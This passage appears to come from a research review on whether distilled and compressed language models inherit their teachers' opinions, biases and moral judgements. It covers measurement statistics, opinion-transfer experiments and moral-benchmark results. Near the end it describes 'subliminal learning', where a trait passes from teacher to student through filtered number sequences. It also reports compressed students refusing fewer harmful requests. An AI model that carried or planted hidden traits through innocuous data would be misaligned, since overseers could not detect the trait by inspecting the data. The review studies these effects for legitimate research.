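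Later studies found the same pattern on a larger scale. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collects 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original on one test. The typical share of items that changed between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. Accuracy was exactly the same in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a 4-bit model got only six fewer of 31,275 questions right than the original, although 436 answers changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right.

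These tests measure knowledge and skill. Social bias is closer to values, and *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested it in 50 quantized models on 13 datasets. Where the overall bias score showed no significant change, 13–14% of responses still flipped between biased and unbiased on two multiple-choice datasets, and 21% did in one set of open-ended conversations. A second model judged the conversations, so some of those flips may be labelling errors. The shifts also differed by group. Across quantized versions of one Qwen model, biased responses about short people fell by 10.3% while those about men rose by 7%.

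Pruning is more directly relevant because some students start as pruned copies of their teachers. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked models questions that could not be answered from the information given, and counted how often the models chose the stereotyped answer instead of "unknown". Removing half of Mistral-7B's weights with a method called Wanda raised its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, by only 3.5%, but raised its share of stereotyped answers from 28% to 52%. The pruned model gave a stereotyped answer at least once on 41% of the items where the original had avoided the stereotype in all five runs.

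A few of those new answers would have appeared without any pruning. A model that gives a stereotyped answer 5% of the time has a 77% chance of giving none in five runs and a 23% chance of giving at least one in the next five. The effect must be small here, because removing 10% of the weights changed only 0.8% of Mistral's unbiased items, but a reader couldn't have known that without such a comparison.

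### Noise between two runs of one model

How far apart would the teacher's answers be from a second set of its own? Ask the teacher in the example for ten answers, then for ten more. The variance of a single answer is

0.6 × 1² + 0.3 × 2² + 0.1 × 3² − 1.5² = 0.45

so the standard error of the difference between the two means is √(0.45/10 + 0.45/10) = 0.30. About a third of such pairs of runs would show a gap of more than 0.30 with no change in the model. With 100 answers per run the standard error falls to 0.095, which is still about the size of student B's difference of 0.1.

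Distances are never negative, so sampling noise in them doesn't average out over many questions as it does in signed differences. Two runs of this teacher with ten answers per question have an expected total variation of about 0.22, which is more than the true 0.20 between the teacher and student A. Adding questions leaves the average near 0.22, but collecting 100 answers per question lowers it to about 0.07. Researchers who sample answers should therefore run the teacher twice and treat the teacher-to-teacher distance as the zero point. Reading option probabilities instead removes this source of noise.

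Some noise remains even then. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted identical models under identical settings and compared 2,400 decisions on tasks such as sorting customer requests. Between 0 and 0.92% of the top choices changed, depending on the software and number format. Running the same weights on different software changed 0.25–0.67%. Quantization to 4 bits changed 3.5–5.8%, well above the noise, but one 8-bit format changed only about 1%, barely more than the noisiest restart. A study that runs the teacher on one system and the student on another adds this kind of difference to the gap it measures between them.

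Correlations between models are limited for the same reason. A student is unlikely to correlate with its teacher more strongly than the teacher does with itself. Rystrøm and colleagues scored the share of answers in favour of each WVS topic and correlated the scores from repeated questioning. The models' correlations were lower than those from resampled human data, which ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. To compare noise with the differences a study is meant to detect, Nguyen and Ahmad add a model's variation across random seeds to its variation across wordings, then divide the sum by the spread between models. The noise was larger than the spread in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question.

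Training also adds variation, because the order of examples and other details depend on a random seed. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), two training runs that differed only in their seed ended with losses 0.013 apart (95% interval 0.005 to 0.021, which excludes zero), so the seed alone made the models differ. A study with only one student and one control student therefore can't rule out the seed as the cause of a difference between them, however many questions they answer.

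To estimate the uncertainty in the teacher's effect, researchers can train several students and several control students. Suppose three students finish with agreement scores of 0.57, 0.60 and 0.63, and three control students with 0.46, 0.50 and 0.54. The difference between the group averages is 0.10. The standard deviations are 0.03 and 0.04, so the standard error is √(0.03²/3 + 0.04²/3) = 0.029. With so few runs, the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.02 to 0.18, which is enough to conclude that the teacher had some effect but not to say how large it was.

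### Testing a gap

Because teacher and student answer the same questions, their answers can be compared with a paired test. The standard error is the standard deviation of the per-question differences divided by √n, where n is the number of questions. Taking differences removes whatever raises or lowers both models' answers to a question. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) found that pairing cut the standard error between models from about 0.016 to 0.013 on 1,497 knowledge questions. When each answer is scored in one of two ways, such as correct or incorrect, McNemar's test compares the number of changes in each direction. For the 436 losses and 430 gains above, the statistic is (436 − 430)/√(436 + 430) = 0.2, far below the 1.96 needed for significance. The test correctly shows no significant change in accuracy, but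 it doesn't measure how many answers changed, which was 866 here.

Other scores require a permutation test. Hua and colleagues repeatedly went through the questions, swapping the original and quantized models' responses at random, and recalculated the bias score each time. If only a few of 1,000 shuffled datasets show a difference as large as the one in the real data, chance is a poor explanation for that difference.

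When a study uses several wordings and repeated answers, mixed-effects regression can handle them together. A version suited to drift is

y = μ + g·S + uᵢ + dᵢ·S + v_w + ε

where y is one answer and S is 1 for the student and 0 for the teacher. The average gap is g. The term uᵢ captures how high both models score on question i, v_w does the same for wording w, and ε is what remains. The term dᵢ is the student's extra drift on question i. Treating questions and wordings as random effects means regarding them as samples from all those a researcher might have used. This model also deals with cancellation: if a student shifts up on half the questions and down on the rest, g is near zero but the spread of dᵢ is large.

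The results of a mixed model depend on which terms it includes. When Mandujano Reyes first fitted one with an effect for each subject area but none for individual questions, he lost almost all the benefit of pairing. For answers on an ordered scale, *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) uses a cumulative link model, which doesn't assume equal steps between options. The version that best fitted its ratings of moral dilemmas let the effect of repetition vary by dilemma. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) includes an effect for wording and warns against treating the residual as pure noise between repeats, because it also contains any interactions the model leaves out.

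Researchers often want to know which questions drifted, which requires testing each one. At the usual 5% threshold, 200 questions with no drift would produce about ten false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00025. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported findings. When Hua and colleagues applied it, the share of changes in overall bias scores that were significant fell from 17.8% to 11.4%.

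### Claims of no drift

A non-significant difference doesn't show that a student kept its teacher's stances, because a small enough study will miss a real difference. Showing that the stances were kept requires an equivalence test. In the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), the researcher first declares a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. Singh sampled 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found that none had a margin declared in advance.

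For answers with two possible values, Singh gives the number of items needed for an 80% chance of passing when the true average difference is zero:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) · √p / m)²

where p is the share of items on which the models disagree and m is the margin. At p = 0.12, the median in Singh's collection, a margin of 2 percentage points requires 1,855 items. By the same formula, the 259 core questions of the WVS, each reduced to two stances, could support a claim of equivalence only to within about 5 points. That is optimistic, because answers to related questions tend to move together and a distilled student may well disagree with its teacher on more than 12% of them.

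Whether two models count as equivalent can depend entirely on the margin. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten pairs of models were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten were at 0.03. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justifies a margin of 5 points on the grounds that the differences of interest are 30 to 48 points, and repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7. A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) found this for four models on matched English and Korean puzzles, where the gaps were at most 4.8 points and the margin was 10.

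For cultural stances, a natural margin would be the difference between two runs of the teacher, or between two countries that researchers regard as culturally close. To show that a student's stances did not drift, the test also has to use the distances for individual questions, because the student that rated both homosexuality and abortion at 7 would pass any equivalence test on its average score.

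## Do students pick up a teacher's opinions from training data that contains no opinions?

Liu and colleagues found that students pick up a small part of a teacher's political, educational or religious lean even in task-only distillation, where the student's training data contains no opinion or value questions. They gave teachers a known lean, had them answer ordinary task questions, and trained students on those answers alone. They then asked the students opinion-poll questions.

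### Teachers with a known lean

The opinion questions came from OpinionQA, the collection of Pew polls of Americans. Liu and colleagues compared three pairs of groups: Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept a question only if it had two to five ordered options and the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the middle of the scale. That left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. Even so, on many of the party questions, Democrats' answers were distributed much like Republicans' answers.

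The researchers trained the teachers on half of the questions in each set and held out the other half. They used GPT-5.6-Sol to reword each training question in 25 ways, with five paraphrases and 20 variants that swapped words for synonyms. This gave 2,500 examples for party. They then varied whose answers the model learned from, using eleven mixtures that ranged from 0% to 100% of one group's answers in steps of ten points.

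They also varied the training method. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce one group's majority answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) presents both groups' answers and makes one more likely relative to the other. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, has the model write eight answers and rewards those that choose the target option. There were five training paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, SFT then DPO then GRPO, and SFT then GRPO then DPO. Every stage before the last used a 50:50 mixture, so the lean came from the last stage. They trained three base models in all these ways, but only Llama-3.1-8B later served as a teacher.

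### More one-sided than the training data

A model's agreement score (Agr) is 1 if its answers always match the group 1 majority and 0 if they always match the group 2 majority. The score excludes answers that match neither majority. On questions outside the training data, these made up 8% to 19% of answers on average, depending on the model and path.

If a model reflected its training data exactly, 60% Democratic answers would give it an agreement score of 0.60. The amplification score measures how far the model overshoots. It equals Agr − p when p, group 1's share of the training answers, is above 0.5, and p − Agr when p is below 0.5. Liu and colleagues average it over eight mixtures, leaving out the balanced one and the two that contain only one group's answers. After SFT on 60% Democratic answers, Llama's agreement score was 0.72, an overshoot of 12 points. After SFT on 40%, it was 0.26,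 an overshoot of 14 points.

When the models were asked the training questions in their original wording, amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, group pair and path. Llama's amplification averaged between 12 and 14 points for each pair of groups. On questions kept out of training, amplification was negative in 43 of 45 combinations. The models still leaned further towards a group as its share of the training data grew, but they leaned less than the mixture did.

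Some of the amplification comes from counting only the top answer. A model that gives the Democratic answer a probability of 0.6 and the Republican answer 0.4 on every question has reproduced a 60:40 mixture exactly, but its agreement score is 1. When the researchers recalculated the scores from full answer distributions, amplification on the training questions shrank for every path, most for SFT, but did not disappear.

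In a second set of runs, the models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option, and their agreement scores no longer overshot the mixture. They had been trained on examples in which GPT-5.4 argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. These models put nearly all the probability on one option whatever the mixture, whereas SFT models that answered directly spread it more evenly when the training data were balanced. The distillation experiment used only teachers from the direct-answer runs, so it can't show whether a teacher trained to reason about opinions passes on less of them.

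A developer might be able to neutralise a teacher before distilling from it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a second round of SFT on roughly balanced data removed every party lean they had trained in. Other methods were less reliable. With DPO followed by GRPO, 4 of 11 Llama models never returned to equal alignment, whichever mixture the last stage used. An agreement score also doesn't show how firmly a model will hold to its answers. When told to disregard the question and give the other party's answer, Llama models whose first training stage had been balanced switched on 33% of the relevant questions, compared with 5–7% for those whose first stage had favoured a party.

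### How much crossed over

Liu and colleagues picked 30 Llama teachers, two with opposite leans for each combination of group pair and training path. On the training questions, the Democratic-leaning teachers scored between 0.70 and 0.77 and the Republican-leaning ones between 0.22 and 0.26. The ranges were 0.92–0.97 and 0.19–0.23 for the education pair, and 0.71–0.75 and 0.06–0.15 for the religion pair.

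Each teacher then answered 5,000 questions from each of three task datasets. In WinoGrande, the teacher chooses which of two things fills a blank, as in "The laptop would not fit into the bag because ___ was too large", and replies 1 or 2. MMLU has four-option questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, which the teacher answers with a letter. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic problems, for which the teacher writes out a solution. Each student was a fresh copy of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base or OLMo-2-1B, which come from different model families, and learned to reproduce one teacher's responses on one dataset. This made 270 students, or 135 pairs whose teachers had opposite leans.

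The preference gap is the difference between the agreement scores of the two students in a pair. It is positive when the student whose teacher sided with group 1 scores higher. If students don't pick up their teachers' opinions, the gap should be zero apart from noise. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points, and each student gap also as a share of the gap between the teachers.

| Models compared | Questions from the teachers' training | Other questions |
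|---|---|---|
| Opposite teachers (Llama-3.1-8B) | 62.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B students | 3.6 (6%) | 3.8 (13%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base students | 1.5 (2%) | 1.0 (3%) |
| OLMo-2-1B students | 5.6 (9%) | 3.8 (13%) |

On a set of 100 party questions, a gap of 3.6 points amounts to three or four answers. The students had seen neither set of questions, and their gaps were about as large on one set as on the other, although the gap between the teachers fell by more than half from one set to the other. So the students learned something more general than the teachers' answers to particular questions.

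The average gap was positive for every training path, pair of groups, student model and task dataset, though individual comparisons may have gone the other way. It was largest for teachers trained with SFT then GRPO, and smallest for those trained with SFT then DPO. Among the pairs of groups, religion produced the strongest transfer. The size of the teachers' lean doesn't explain this, because the religion teachers were about 65 points apart on their training questions and the education teachers were about 75 points apart.

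Qwen3-1.7B-Base showed the least transfer, although training did change it. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 68.9% to 29.6% after it learned from teachers that scored only 40.9%. Belonging to the teacher's model family did not determine how much of the lean a student picked up, since OLMo picked up at least as much as the smaller Llama. The OLMo result is unexpected given earlier work on "subliminal learning", in which a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer them too. Anthropic reported that this happened only when teacher and student shared a base model.

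Some of these gaps are small enough that they could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues repeated the opinion training with three random seeds and found that agreement scores typically varied by between 1.2 and 7.6 points, depending on the model and path. They give no such figure for distillation. If each student's score varies by 4 points from seed to seed, the difference between two students has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²) = 5.7 points, and the average over a student model's 45 pairs has a standard error of 5.7/√45 = 0.84. The Llama and OLMo gaps are more than four times the standard error. The Qwen gaps, at 1.5 and 1.0, are less than twice the standard error and could be noise. This calculation understates the uncertainty a little, because all the pairs answered the same few hundred questions, and averaging over more students doesn't correct for an unrepresentative set of questions.

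Students can pick up a much larger share of the difference between teachers in other conditions. In Tang and Yen's experiment with harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers, the two main teachers differed by 31.4 points in how often they avoided harm. Students that learned from their written answers to science and reasoning questions differed by 27.7 points in one model and 23.5 in another, or 88% and 75% of the teachers' gap. That test measured choices in business scenarios, not poll answers, and the two studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. One difference is how much information each example could contain. Tang and Yen used full step-by-step solutions, whereas two of the three datasets in the opinion experiment gave the student a single number or letter per question.

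### An opinion or an option number

The poll questions and WinoGrande both had numbered options, so a student might have learned to favor certain numbers. This would look like an opinion in an agreement score.

The teachers had such habits. They answered 54.2% of WinoGrande questions correctly on average, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The answer "1" was correct for 51% of the questions, but individual teachers chose it anywhere from 13% to 95% of the time. In one pair of religion teachers, trained with SFT then GRPO, the rates of choosing "1" differed by 65 percentage points. On all five paths, the evangelical-leaning teacher chose "1" less often than its opposite.

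This matters because the evangelical majority's answer had the higher number on 67% of the religion questions used in training. If two students have no religious opinions, but one picks the higher-numbered of the two majority answers on an extra 10% of questions, its agreement score rises by about 0.10 × (0.67 − 0.33), or 3.4 points, roughly the size of the gaps in the table. Another concern is that transfer was strongest for religion and for SFT then GRPO, the same group pair and path that produced the 65-point difference.

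Liu and colleagues reply that the gap also appeared with the other two datasets. On MMLU, opposite teachers chose the four letters at similar rates, and GSM8K has no answer options. This is a good argument that number habits aren't the whole explanation, but they could still account for part of the gaps in the table, which are averages over all three datasets.

Liu and colleagues also tested the models they had trained on opinions with the answer options in reverse order, so that the answer formerly numbered 1 came last. A model that had learned an opinion would still choose the same answer under its new number. In most cases, however, the more Democratic answers the models had trained on, the less Democratic they now appeared. The researchers conclude that the models had learned preferences associated with the option labels. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the link between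 training mixture and score, slightly after SFT alone and heavily on other paths.

The teachers opposed to the evangelical position must have learned which number went with which question, rather than favouring one number throughout. They scored 0.15 or less on the religion training questions, whereas always choosing the lower-numbered majority answer would give about 0.33. The evidence is weaker for the evangelical-leaning teachers, which scored 0.71–0.75, because always choosing the higher number would give 0.67.

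The next step is to test the students with the answer options in both orders. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) does this for models fine-tuned on data with no obvious ideological content, averaging their answers to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test over the two orders. One model, Music-Right, scored in the right-wing authoritarian quadrant. These models were fine-tuned in the ordinary way rather than distilled, but the result suggests that an indirect shift in political answers need not depend on the order of the options. Until someone runs the same check on distilled students, the gaps in the table are better evidence that students picked up something from the teacher than that they picked up its opinions.

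### The distance between student and teacher

The published averages set a lower limit on the teacher-student gap, which the preference gap does not measure. The opposite teachers were 62.8 points apart on their training questions, while the Llama students were 3.6 points apart. The distances from each student to its own teacher must therefore add up to at least 62.8 − 3.6 = 59.2 points, an average of nearly 30 points per student. On the other questions, the same calculation gives a minimum average of about 13 points per student. By this measure, the students inherited a little of their teachers' stances but remained far from them.

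It also isn't clear what opinions the students started with. Liu and colleagues chose not to interpret base models' answers before opinion training, because the three they examined picked the first option on at least 94.9% of questions. Their students were also base models. Both students in a pair could therefore have shifted by about 10 points in the same direction, one slightly further than the other.

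Training students on a neutral teacher's answers would help to settle this. Liu and colleagues had suitable teachers, which were trained on balanced opinions and scored between 0.40 and 0.58. They counted which options these teachers chose on WinoGrande and MMLU, but report no students trained on those answers. Shared shifts are a real possibility. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes students from several families whose measured preferences for animals and plants moved substantially after training on data from an unaltered Qwen teacher. Any such shared shift cancels out of the preference gap, so the gap is a poor guide to how a student's answers will change overall.

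### Deliberately opposed teachers

The teachers might seem unrealistically partisan because they were very one-sided on their training questions, but they were quite ordinary on the other questions. Making them one-sided took surprisingly little imbalance in the training data. Of the 30 teachers, 16 came from a 60:40 or 40:60 mixture in the last stage, and only one came from a mixture with no opposing answers. On the other questions, a gap of 29.2 points between two teachers puts each about 15 points from equal alignment, if they sit evenly on either side of it. Released instruction-tuned versions of the three base models, which Liu and colleagues had not trained on opinions, were on average 14 points away on the same questions.

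The direction of the teachers' leans is more artificial than their strength, because developers choosing between two released teachers won't usually find that one answers like a Democrat and the other like a Republican. On questions outside the teachers' training, the average gap between the students was about a tenth of the gap between the teachers. If that ratio held for two real teachers 10 points apart, the choice between them would move the student by 1 point, which is less than one answer in 52 on the religion set.

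Even a strong lean in a model's opinions would barely show up on general benchmarks. Liu and colleagues tested their opinion-trained models on eight measures of ability, including mathematics, science and instruction following, and found no systematic relationship between the scores and the opinion mixture. Scores on two of three social-bias tests also stayed fairly stable as the mixture changed. Only opinion questions clearly distinguished a teacher trained on one group's answers from one trained on the other's.

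The choice of groups limits what the experiment can establish about culture. Democrats and Republicans answer the same polls in the same language about the same country, and a model has probably been trained on a lot of text about how they differ. National populations also differ in which questions they consider open to debate. The comparison between evangelical Protestants and other Americans comes closest to the cultural contrasts in the World Values Survey, which places countries on its cultural map partly by how important God is to their people, but both groups still belong to one society.

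The method would be fairly easy to apply to cultural differences. A researcher could take World Values Survey questions on which the Danish and Jordanian majorities fall on opposite sides of the scale, train one teacher towards each majority's answers, and distil a student from each teacher on arithmetic. Adding a neutral teacher and asking every question in both option orders would fill the two largest gaps in the American experiment.

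## Do distilled students give the same answers as their teachers on moral-judgement tests?

Distilled students score below their teachers on several moral-judgement tests. A lower score could reflect changed values, lost ability, or a change in the student's willingness to give a verdict. The published results provide fairly good evidence of changed willingness and some evidence of lost ability, but they don't show whether any student's moral stances changed.

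### Llama, Qwen and their compressed students

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with compressed versions of each. Two of these are the half-size Minitron students that Sreenivas and colleagues pruned and distilled from Llama. Minitron-Depth has fewer layers than its teacher, and Minitron-Width has narrower ones. LRC-4B is a student of Qwen made with "soft" pruning, which compresses the teacher's weights instead of deleting some of them.

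The table gives the scores in per cent. Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS each supplied 500 items. MoralChoice has clear scenarios (low ambiguity) and dilemmas (high ambiguity).

| Model | Social Chemistry 101 | ETHICS | MoralChoice, low ambiguity | MoralChoice, high ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.77 | 66.18 | 98.98 | 98.24 |
| Llama, 4-bit (AWQ) | 61.09 | 65.92 | 98.54 | 98.24 |
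| Minitron-Depth | 50.40 | 46.11 | 90.39 | 65.44 |
| Minitron-Width | 56.22 | 63.89 | 81.22 | 74.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.87 | 72.47 | 99.85 | 99.85 |
| LRC-4B | 65.48 | 72.26 | 99.13 | 86.62 |

Some of these gaps mean little. Minitron-Width's ETHICS score is 2.3 points below its teacher's, and with 500 items the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points if the errors are independent. Its gap of 6.6 points on Social Chemistry is larger, but an 8-bit copy of Llama, with no retraining, fell by 9 points on the same test. Two copies with half their weights set to zero scored about 67, higher than the original, so the test isn't a sensitive measure of moral change.

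Minitron-Depth's 46.11 on ETHICS is a real fall, but roughly what guessing would produce on two-choice questions. The Minitron students' results on the clear MoralChoice scenarios could also be partly guesswork. If a student answers as its teacher would when it understands a scenario and guesses otherwise, these results imply that Minitron-Depth guessed on 18% of the scenarios and Minitron-Width on 36%.

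The two Minitron students also rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Minitron-Depth is 9 points ahead on the clear MoralChoice scenarios and 18 points behind on ETHICS. A general loss of moral understanding or a general loosening of standards should have put the same student behind on both. The question format may explain the reversal, since MoralChoice offers two actions and ETHICS typically asks for a verdict on one. Both students were poor at following instructions, scoring 14.00% and 12.67% on the IFBench test, against 28.33% for Llama.

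The study's overall results are further evidence for lost ability. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, von Rad and colleagues found that ethics scores rose and fell with general performance (a rank correlation of at least 0.73), while safety scores did not (−0.04). However, the combined ethics score is an imperfect measure of moral judgement, because a third of it comes from questions about matters such as the model's awareness of its own capabilities.

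### Declining to choose

Scores fall most on the high-ambiguity scenarios, where their meaning is least obvious. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer and colleagues pair each of these scenarios with two unfavourable actions, so a model can't be right or wrong. Von Rad and colleagues take their scoring from *TrustLLM* (2024), a benchmark covering six aspects of trustworthiness, including machine ethics, but they don't define the score for these scenarios.

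The score is most likely the share of scenarios in which the model declines to choose, because accuracy would make no sense here and von Rad and colleagues judged MoralChoice answers with a classifier they also use to tell safe refusals from harmful replies. On this reading, the teacher, Llama, declined to choose in all but 12 of the 680 dilemmas, while its students Minitron-Width and Minitron-Depth declined in all but 176 and 235.

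LRC-4B is the most informative of the three students. It scored within 2 points of its teacher on Social Chemistry, ETHICS and the clear MoralChoice scenarios, so it could evidently still understand and answer moral questions. Yet it took a side in 91 dilemmas, while Qwen did so in only one. Because the change was confined to the dilemmas, a weaker habit of declining to take a side explains it better than lost ability does. The student's refusal rate for requests for harmful help also fell, from 90.97% to 81.18%.

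The distilled students had the lowest scores on the dilemmas in both the Llama and Qwen families, and compression alone doesn't seem to explain this. None of the Llama copies that von Rad and colleagues pruned or quantized without retraining scored below 80%, and none of the Qwen copies scored below 98%. Retraining on general text may have weakened a behaviour that came from instruction tuning. The comparison isn't quite fair to the Minitron students, though, because their makers removed whole layers or narrowed them, while the other pruning methods only set individual weights to zero.

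The Minitron students may also never have had the habit. Von Rad and colleagues generally used instruction-tuned models, but they don't specify whether these two students descend from the instruction-tuned Llama or from the base model, which isn't trained to respond to users. If they descend from the base model, their lack of that training accounts for part of the gap. Their other scores fit this explanation. They refused about 36% of requests for harmful help, against 87% for Llama, and followed instructions half as well. LRC-4B followed instructions nearly as well as its teacher (27.33% against 30.00%), so its result is easier to trust.

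Averaging the two halves of MoralChoice hides differences between the students. The two Minitron students have almost identical averages (77.92 and 77.67), although one made many more errors on clear cases and the other took sides more often in dilemmas.

Users would notice if a student took sides more often than its teacher, but that change doesn't show which side the student took. There is also little to compare the student's choices with, because a teacher that declines to choose hasn't expressed a stance. Measuring the probability that each model gives to the two actions, as Scherrer and colleagues do, would uncover a preference in both models.

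### Students of a reasoning model

By contrast, distillation from a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, appears to increase refusals. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested four students of DeepSeek-R1 on 1,000 short scenarios from ETHICS, which the models had to judge "wrong" or "not wrong". On average, the students were right 52.49% of the time and refused 32.00% of the questions, compared with 59.14% and 0.52% for instruction-tuned models without reasoning training.

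Most of that fall in accuracy comes from averaging over different sets of models. The 59.14% average includes a fifth model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which scored 82.20% and has no distilled counterpart in the study. Without it, the average is 53.38%, and the fall shrinks from 6.7 points to 0.9. The table shows the four matched pairs.

| Pair | Accuracy, instruct model | Accuracy, student | Refusals, instruct model | Refusals, student |
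|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 68.00 | 66.73 | 0.00 | 49.80 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.30 | 58.24 | 0.00 | 15.70 |
| Llama 8B | 26.39 | 27.50 | 1.10 | 41.10 |
| Qwen 14B | 48.83 | 57.51 | 1.50 | 21.40 |

The average change is small, but one pair fell by 12 points and another rose by 9. The same correction applies when the prompt tells the model to disregard human morality. It lowers the starting figure from 70.35% to 63.84%, so the fall to 62.44% is smaller than reported.

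How researchers score refusals matters more than any of this. Kini and colleagues appear to calculate accuracy only over the questions a model answered, since they give no accuracy score for a model that refused every question. The smallest student answered about half of the questions and got two thirds of those right. If refusals counted as errors, its score would be 0.502 × 66.73% = 33.5%, about half the score of its instruction-tuned counterpart. The students' average across all four pairs would fall from 53% to 36%. Distillation therefore lowered these students' average accuracy by either 1 point or 17 points, depending on whether refusals count as errors.

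It is also unclear whether the refusals express reluctance to pass moral judgement. The students' average refusal rate rose from 32% to 57% when the prompt included five worked examples showing how to answer, and fell to 21% when the prompt told them to disregard morality. Another model, fine-tuned on demonstrations of reasoning, refused every question when given no examples and none when given five. Moral reluctance is unlikely to produce this pattern. If the scoring counts answers without a clear verdict as refusals, the pattern might instead arise because models often fail to end their reasoning with one.

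Refusals also distort accuracy on the remaining questions. With five examples, the smallest student was right on 91.87% of the questions it answered, compared with 59.30% for its counterpart, but it answered only a quarter of all the questions and may have answered just the easy ones.

The Llama row in the table is another reason for caution. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B got 26.39% right, far worse than guessing, while the Llama-3.1-8B in *UNICOMP* got 66.18% on that paper's own sample from ETHICS. This 40-point difference is more plausibly due to prompts, answer formats or scoring than to a model that judges right and wrong backwards. It is about twice the widest ETHICS gap between a student and its comparison model in the two tables above.

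Kini and colleagues also measured how far the smallest student's text on moral questions diverged from that of its instruction-tuned counterpart. The KL divergence was 26.59, compared with 8.59 between the instruction-tuned model and its own base version. They note that small differences at each token add up over a long chain of reasoning. A student that reasoned at length could therefore show a large divergence even if its verdict stayed the same.

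These figures compare the students with models other than their teacher, so they don't measure the teacher-student gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator TrustLLM Benchmark* (2025) gives DeepSeek-R1 0.89 out of 1 for ethics, but that score covers several tests and can't be compared with the students' accuracy on a single test. These results don't show whether the students moved towards R1's moral judgements or away from them.

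### Lost ability or changed values

To tell whether a student is weaker than its teacher or has different standards, researchers need to know which way its errors go. Suppose half of the scenarios in a test describe wrong acts, and two students each judge 87% of the scenarios correctly. Their teacher calls 90% of the wrong acts wrong, and 10% of the acceptable ones. One student is lenient and calls 78% of the wrong acts and 4% of the acceptable ones wrong. The other is confused, and its figures are 87% and 13%.

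Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgements, separates the two cases. Let h be the share of wrong acts that a model calls wrong, f the share of acceptable acts that it calls wrong, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model tells the two kinds of act apart. The criterion, c, measures the model's threshold for calling an act wrong. The teacher has d′ = 2.56 and c = 0. The lenient student has d′ = 2.52 and c = 0.49, so it distinguishes the acts almost as well as the teacher but has a higher threshold for calling them wrong. The confused student has d′ = 2.25 and c = 0. A shift in c doesn't prove that a student's stance has changed, because a bias toward the phrase "not wrong" would also produce one, but researchers can check for that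 by changing the answer words.

Neither study publishes the counts needed for this calculation. Von Rad and colleagues report only overall scores. Kini and colleagues report a false positive rate, defined as how often a model judges an immoral act to be moral. But for the distilled students on short scenarios, this rate always equals 100 minus the accuracy, so it adds no information about direction.

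A model's moral preferences can at least shift without much change in its general language ability. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026), Shubham, Vyas and colleagues adjusted small students using pairs of statements, such as "I borrowed money from someone and paid it back" and a version in which the speaker never returned it. For a GPT-2 student with 760 million parameters, the adjustment improved a log-odds measure of preference for the moral statements by 8.55%, while perplexity rose by only 1.3%. They suggest that distillation can weaken this preference, because the training text contains few moral examples and a small student learns the most common patterns first. They give no scores for the teachers, so this remains a conjecture. An advantage of their measure is that a model can't refuse to answer.

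Models with equal scores can also give different answers, as the quantized models did. LRC-4B and Qwen scored 72.26% and 72.47% on ETHICS. If both answered the same two-choice questions, they could have agreed on anywhere from 45% to more than 99% of them. If their errors were unrelated, they would have agreed on about 60%.

The questions a teacher gets wrong may be the most useful for studying whether a student inherited its judgements. A student that learned moral judgement elsewhere should often match the answer key on these questions, while one that inherited its teacher's judgements should repeat the teacher's mistakes. Some mistakes will coincide because the scenarios are hard for every model, so a control student has to answer the same questions.

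## What carries a disposition from teacher to student, and when does it fail to transfer?

The students that Liu and colleagues trained on arithmetic solutions shifted a little towards their teachers' politics, so something in the solutions probably carried the political lean. One way to look for what carries a trait is to train a student on text with as little meaning as possible. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, did this with lists of numbers. They call the transfer of a trait through unrelated text "subliminal learning".

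### Number sequences

The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and think about them all the time, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. Copies trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction showed no comparable shift. The results were similar for nine other animals and trees.

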